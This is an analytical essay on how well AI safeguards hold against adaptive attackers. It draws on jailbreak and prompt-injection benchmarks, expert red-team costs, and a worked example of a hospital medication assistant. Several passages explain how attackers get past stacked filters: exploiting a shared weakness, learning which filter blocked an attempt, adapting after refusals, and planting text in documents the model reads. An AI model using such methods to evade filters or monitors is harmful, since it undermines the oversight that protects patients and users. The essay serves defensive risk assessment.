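The company that sells a model usually also investigates its misuse. Anthropic had the conversation logs for the espionage campaign, but it released few technical details, and some security researchers complained that they couldn't check its account. The figure for how much of the work the AI did is therefore Anthropic's own estimate. Attackers who run a downloadable model on their own computers may leave no logs with any developer.

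The reports also don't give the number of attempts. The 30 or so targets were from one campaign that Anthropic caught. Nobody knows how many other groups tried the same pretext and gave up when the model refused, so nobody can calculate how often such an attempt succeeds.

Developers could provide better evidence by depositing their lists of expected misuses with an outside body before each release. Independent reviewers could then compare incidents with the sealed list, and nobody could broaden an entry later to fit what had happened. The comparison would still leave out incidents that went unnoticed.

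### How far each list can go

The evidence best supports listing types of harm. In the two cases from 2025 the harm was a familiar crime, and for a narrow product like the medication assistant, doctors and pharmacists already know most of the ways a prescription can hurt someone. None of the experiments measured this kind of list directly, so the support comes from a few cases and general experience. Developers of general-purpose models also deliberately shorten the list when they consider only large-scale harms.

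Types of attack are harder to list in advance. Public catalogues covered the main routes in the two cases from 2025, at least broadly, and research papers had already described the type of attack that users tried on Tay. These cases are some evidence that attackers do not usually use wholly new methods. But the STRIDE experiment suggests that one team may miss most of the entries that apply to its own system. A company therefore has good reason to use several teams and more than one method, and to treat the combined list as incomplete.

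None of this evidence suggests that a team can list every successful input for a system that accepts free text. Even a short message has far more possible wordings than anyone can test, and an attacker who finds one working sentence can usually rephrase it. A team can list the successful inputs if the system has very few possible inputs, such as a form with fixed choices. If the inputs are open-ended but the outputs are few, the team can list the dangerous outputs instead, as the hospital does when it blocks every dose above a patient's safe limit.

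Even three complete lists would not be enough to identify a man who invents a sleep disorder to get a sedative, because honest patients send the same message.

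## Whether risk controls hold against an attacker who adapts

A company that can't list every attack can still add controls that each work against many attacks. To decide how many it needs, it has to know how well they work. Safety engineers usually rely on a tested failure rate. If a scanner misses 1 person in 1,000 during its tests, they expect it to prevent 999 of the next 1,000 accidents. That is reasonable if the accidents resemble the tests, but an attacker can learn from each failed attempt and try something else.

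### Three filters with one weakness

Suppose the medication assistant's maker puts three filters in front of the model, each a program that screens messages for signs of manipulation. In tests, each filter misses 10% of harmful messages. If the misses are independent, $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of harmful messages get past all three. If the filters share one weakness, they all miss the same messages, and 10% get through.

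Industrial engineers know this problem as common-cause failure. Three pressure sensors may each be reliable, but a flooded cabinet can disable all of them at once. To allow for this, engineers who follow IEC 61508 often assume that a fraction $\beta$ of each device's failures also affects the others. If each of three devices fails with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{all three fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^3$$

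For hardware, engineers typically put $\beta$ at a few per cent, depending on whether the devices share a power supply, a location or a design. The same formula gives these results for the filters:

| Share of misses in common | Harmful messages that get through | At least one success in 20 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 11% | 99.7% |
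| All | 10% | 88% | Almost 100% |

The 63% is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, which assumes the attempts are independent. Even the best set of filters therefore gives weak protection if someone can send 1,000 messages unnoticed.

Engineers can estimate $\beta$ for sensors because nobody is searching for conditions that disable all three, whereas an attacker does search for messages that all three filters miss. If the maker built the filters from the same language model or trained them on the same examples, such messages probably exist. A $\beta$ of 5% in tests is then a poor guide to what the attacker will send once he has found one.

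An attacker also benefits from learning which filter blocked a message. If three independent filters each let through one attempt in ten, getting past all three at once takes 1,000 attempts on average. If the assistant reveals which filter blocked each attempt, and the attacker can keep whatever worked, he needs only about $10 + 10 + 10 = 30$. The maker can hinder this by sending the same reply whichever filter blocked the message.

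Real attempts are not independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which strong prompt injections against Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The measured rate probably rose more slowly because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Assuming independence overstated the risk in this test, but it would understate the risk from an attacker whose chances improve as he learns.

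### What a fixed test can show

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that anyone can download. They sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, first plainly and then in forms altered by known jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the altered ones.

The increase was largest for requests that the models usually refused when they were stated plainly. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. Testing only plain requests would have underestimated the failure rate for violent crime by a factor of ten. That estimate would also have been based on only three unsafe answers out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models.

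Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attacks, but Maple and colleagues point out that the models may instead have failed to understand the altered requests. In that case, a more capable model might answer the same requests.

The rates are rough. Language models judged the answers, and on a sample that people had labelled, they passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. That false alarm rate can't have applied to the whole benchmark, because the judges would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, twice the share they did flag. The labelled answers may have been harder to judge, but the size of the error in the main run is unknown. Maple and colleagues also advise against treating the rates as precise.

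Each attack in the benchmark was a single message, and nobody changed it after a refusal. Such a test can only give an upper bound on robustness. If $T$ is the set of attacks in the test and $A$ is the larger set open to an attacker, then for a design $\theta$ with loss $L$

$$\max_{x \in A} L(\theta, x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in T} L(\theta, x)$$

An attacker may have a stronger attack than any tested, so a system may be less secure than its test result suggests. If the judges are accurate, the result doesn't understate security against an attacker who can use every attack in the test. But judges who wrongly count failed attacks as successes can make a system look weaker than it is, and ordinary users who don't know the tested methods may succeed less often than the result suggests.

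Attacks can succeed far more often when they adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks on two defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time in a fixed test, and more than 95% of the time once the attacks adapted. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends that every test of resistance to prompt injection include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

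### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Some testers let experts adapt their attacks and record how much effort a successful one takes. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the time AISI's experts needed, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covers a later AISI test.

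*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost in dollars. Developers more often report the success rate within a set number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and VentureBeat reproduce such figures from Anthropic's reports.

| System | Type of attack | Effort | Result |
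|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models six months apart | Jailbreak | Expert time until success | 10 minutes, then 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Jailbreak | 6 hours of expert time | Worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Jailbreak | Under $300 each | Succeeded |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Jailbreak | An estimated $14,000 | No universal jailbreak found |
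| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection | 15 attempts | 2.0% success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt injection | 15 attempts | 20.0% success |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | Prompt injection | 200 attempts | 0% success |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface with safeguards | Prompt injection | 200 attempts | 57.1% success |

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compiles developers' figures on how often prompt injection succeeds within ten attempts. The success rate fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

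Safeguards have clearly improved, though unevenly. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as long to jailbreak the later one for biological misuse. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. He attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards, since a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance.

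GPT-5.6 Sol also appears twice in the table, with very different results. It resisted users seeking help with an attack, but was fairly easy to manipulate through text planted by an outsider. A hospital that chose a model for its resistance to jailbreaks could therefore still be vulnerable to an attack through an altered drug leaflet.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule used for the robot cell's detector, the true success rate could still be up to about 2.3% even if those scenarios were a random sample, and it could be higher against a skilled attacker, who doesn't choose attacks at random.

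Results measured in hours, dollars and attempts are also hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

### What each control depends on

The assistant's maker can avoid part of this problem by asking which controls would still protect patients if an attacker controlled everything the model wrote.

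| Control | What it depends on | Effect if an attacker controls the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals | The model | None |
| Separate filters | Another program's ability to recognise harmful text | Uncertain, because the attacker may get past the filters too |
| Limits on access and tools | Permissions set in ordinary software | Unchanged |
| Identity checks | Accounts, passwords and the staff who issue them | Unchanged, but no help against a real or stolen account |
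| Human sign-off | The clinician's time, attention and other sources of information | Weaker, because the attacker writes what the clinician reads |
| Limits on physical effect | Pharmacies, packaging and supplies | Unchanged |

In the hospital, a manipulated model could still only draft orders for approved drugs, and the ordering program would block any dose outside the patient's safe range. The model also has no password for sending orders to the pharmacy. These limits work because the programs that enforce them don't rely on the model to judge whether an order is safe.

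The attacker could still make the model choose a drug that is safe alone but dangerous with another the patient takes, so the ordering program has to check combinations as well as doses. He could also make the model leave out a drug the patient needs, or tell a patient directly to stop taking a blood thinner. That advice would never become an order, so no dose check would catch it. For the most dangerous drugs, the hospital could let the assistant send patients only fixed texts that pharmacists have approved.

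Sign-off by a clinician protects less against an attacker than its record with ordinary errors suggests. Bengio and colleagues warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system more than they should. A manipulated model can also attach a convincing reason to every bad draft. If clinicians catch 90 of every 100 accidental errors but only 30 of every 100 drafts written to deceive them, 70 bad orders get through instead of 10. Clinicians have a better chance of catching these drafts if the system takes the patient's own message and medical record from a source the model can't change and shows them beside the draft.

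Fixed rules can also govern what reaches the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which controls how information flows through an AI agent. Such a rule could prevent text on outside websites from affecting any dose, however persuasive the text is, but it covers only the flows that the maker remembers to restrict.

Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 suggest that such limits may matter a lot. Attacks on the model never succeeded in a restricted setting but succeeded more than half the time in a freer one. The tasks differed too, so the restrictions may not explain the whole gap. Restrictions also make a product less useful. For example, an assistant that can't read new treatment guidelines from outside websites will sometimes give outdated advice.

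Against the man who invents a sleep disorder, the useful controls are still the pharmacy check and the dyed tablets.

### Test evidence with an expiry date

Industrial engineers already accept that test results become outdated. A shutdown valve can seize without anyone noticing, so plants test it at regular intervals. If hidden faults arise at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and the plant tests every $T$ years, the valve is out of action about $\lambda T/2$ of the time. With one fault per 100 years and a yearly test, that is 0.5% of the time.

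The maker of the assistant could do a similar calculation. Suppose a new jailbreak that works on the assistant appears $k$ times a year, the maker tests for new methods every $T$ days, and a repair takes $F$ days. If the exposed periods don't overlap, the assistant is exposed for about

$$k\left(\frac{T}{2} + F\right) \text{ days a year}$$

With six new jailbreaks a year and five-day repairs, monthly tests leave the assistant exposed for 120 days a year. Weekly tests reduce this to 51 days and daily tests to 33. With daily tests, most of the exposure comes from repair time, so the maker would gain more from faster repairs than from more frequent tests. The formula assumes that the tests find every new jailbreak. $k$ depends on attackers, so it can change much faster than a valve's fault rate.

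The maker needs to measure $F$, for example by giving its team a planted flaw without warning and timing the repair. It can also learn of flaws sooner by making them easy to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report it.

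A fix also changes the system that testers examined. After AISI found the jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore describes an earlier version. The assistant's maker should repeat its own tests and analysis whenever it changes the model or connects a new tool or document source.

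Evidence that a control works can go out of date even if nothing in the hospital changes, because attackers get better tools. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, after the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median run took about 15 hours and cost about $168.

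The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) explains that the network had no human defenders and that the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that they would succeed against a well-defended hospital. It still led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to advise organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. If the hospital estimated in 2025 how long a break-in takes, it should redo that estimate, even if the estimate doesn't expire for another year.

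Developers can't maintain downloaded models in this way, so they have to build in any protection before release. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models was effective, but that further training by someone else might undo the protection.

### Cost and detection

A defence can be worth having even if somebody can eventually break it. Testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they resist experts with tools, and a 30-minute safe is good enough if guards arrive in 20. Similarly, a safeguard that resists jailbreaks for seven hours is useful if the company can notice the attack and close the account in that time.

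Detection changes the earlier arithmetic. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and each failed attempt leads to discovery with probability $d$, which ends the attack. The attacker's chance of succeeding before someone stops him is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)d}$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success ($s$) and there is no detection, an attacker who never gives up eventually succeeds. If monitoring catches 5% of failed attempts, his chance of ever succeeding falls to about 2%. But if the filters share a weakness that raises $s$ to 10%, the same monitoring leaves him a 69% chance. Monitoring is therefore most useful when the other controls already make success rare. It also can't detect attempts that the attacker makes on a similar model he runs himself.

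Some specialists have become more optimistic that developers can build effective defences against people determined to cause harm. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, as fairly pessimistic about this until recently. Two of the four models on his organisation's leaderboard withstood every attack its testers ran, which gives some grounds for optimism.

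Still, $14,000 is less than half of the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues used to define a novice in their example safety case. A universal jailbreak also has to be found only once, so 1,000 people splitting the cost of a $14,000 jailbreak would pay $14 each.

Attackers can also look for a cheaper target. FAR.AI's testers got past Grok 4.5's safeguards in its weakest subject for $24, so someone who wants help that any capable model could give has little reason to attack the best-defended one. But someone who wants to harm patients at a particular hospital has to get past the controls on that hospital's assistant or find another way into the hospital. Raising the cost of attacking a system therefore protects the hospital's patients more reliably than it protects the public from misuse of general-purpose chatbots.
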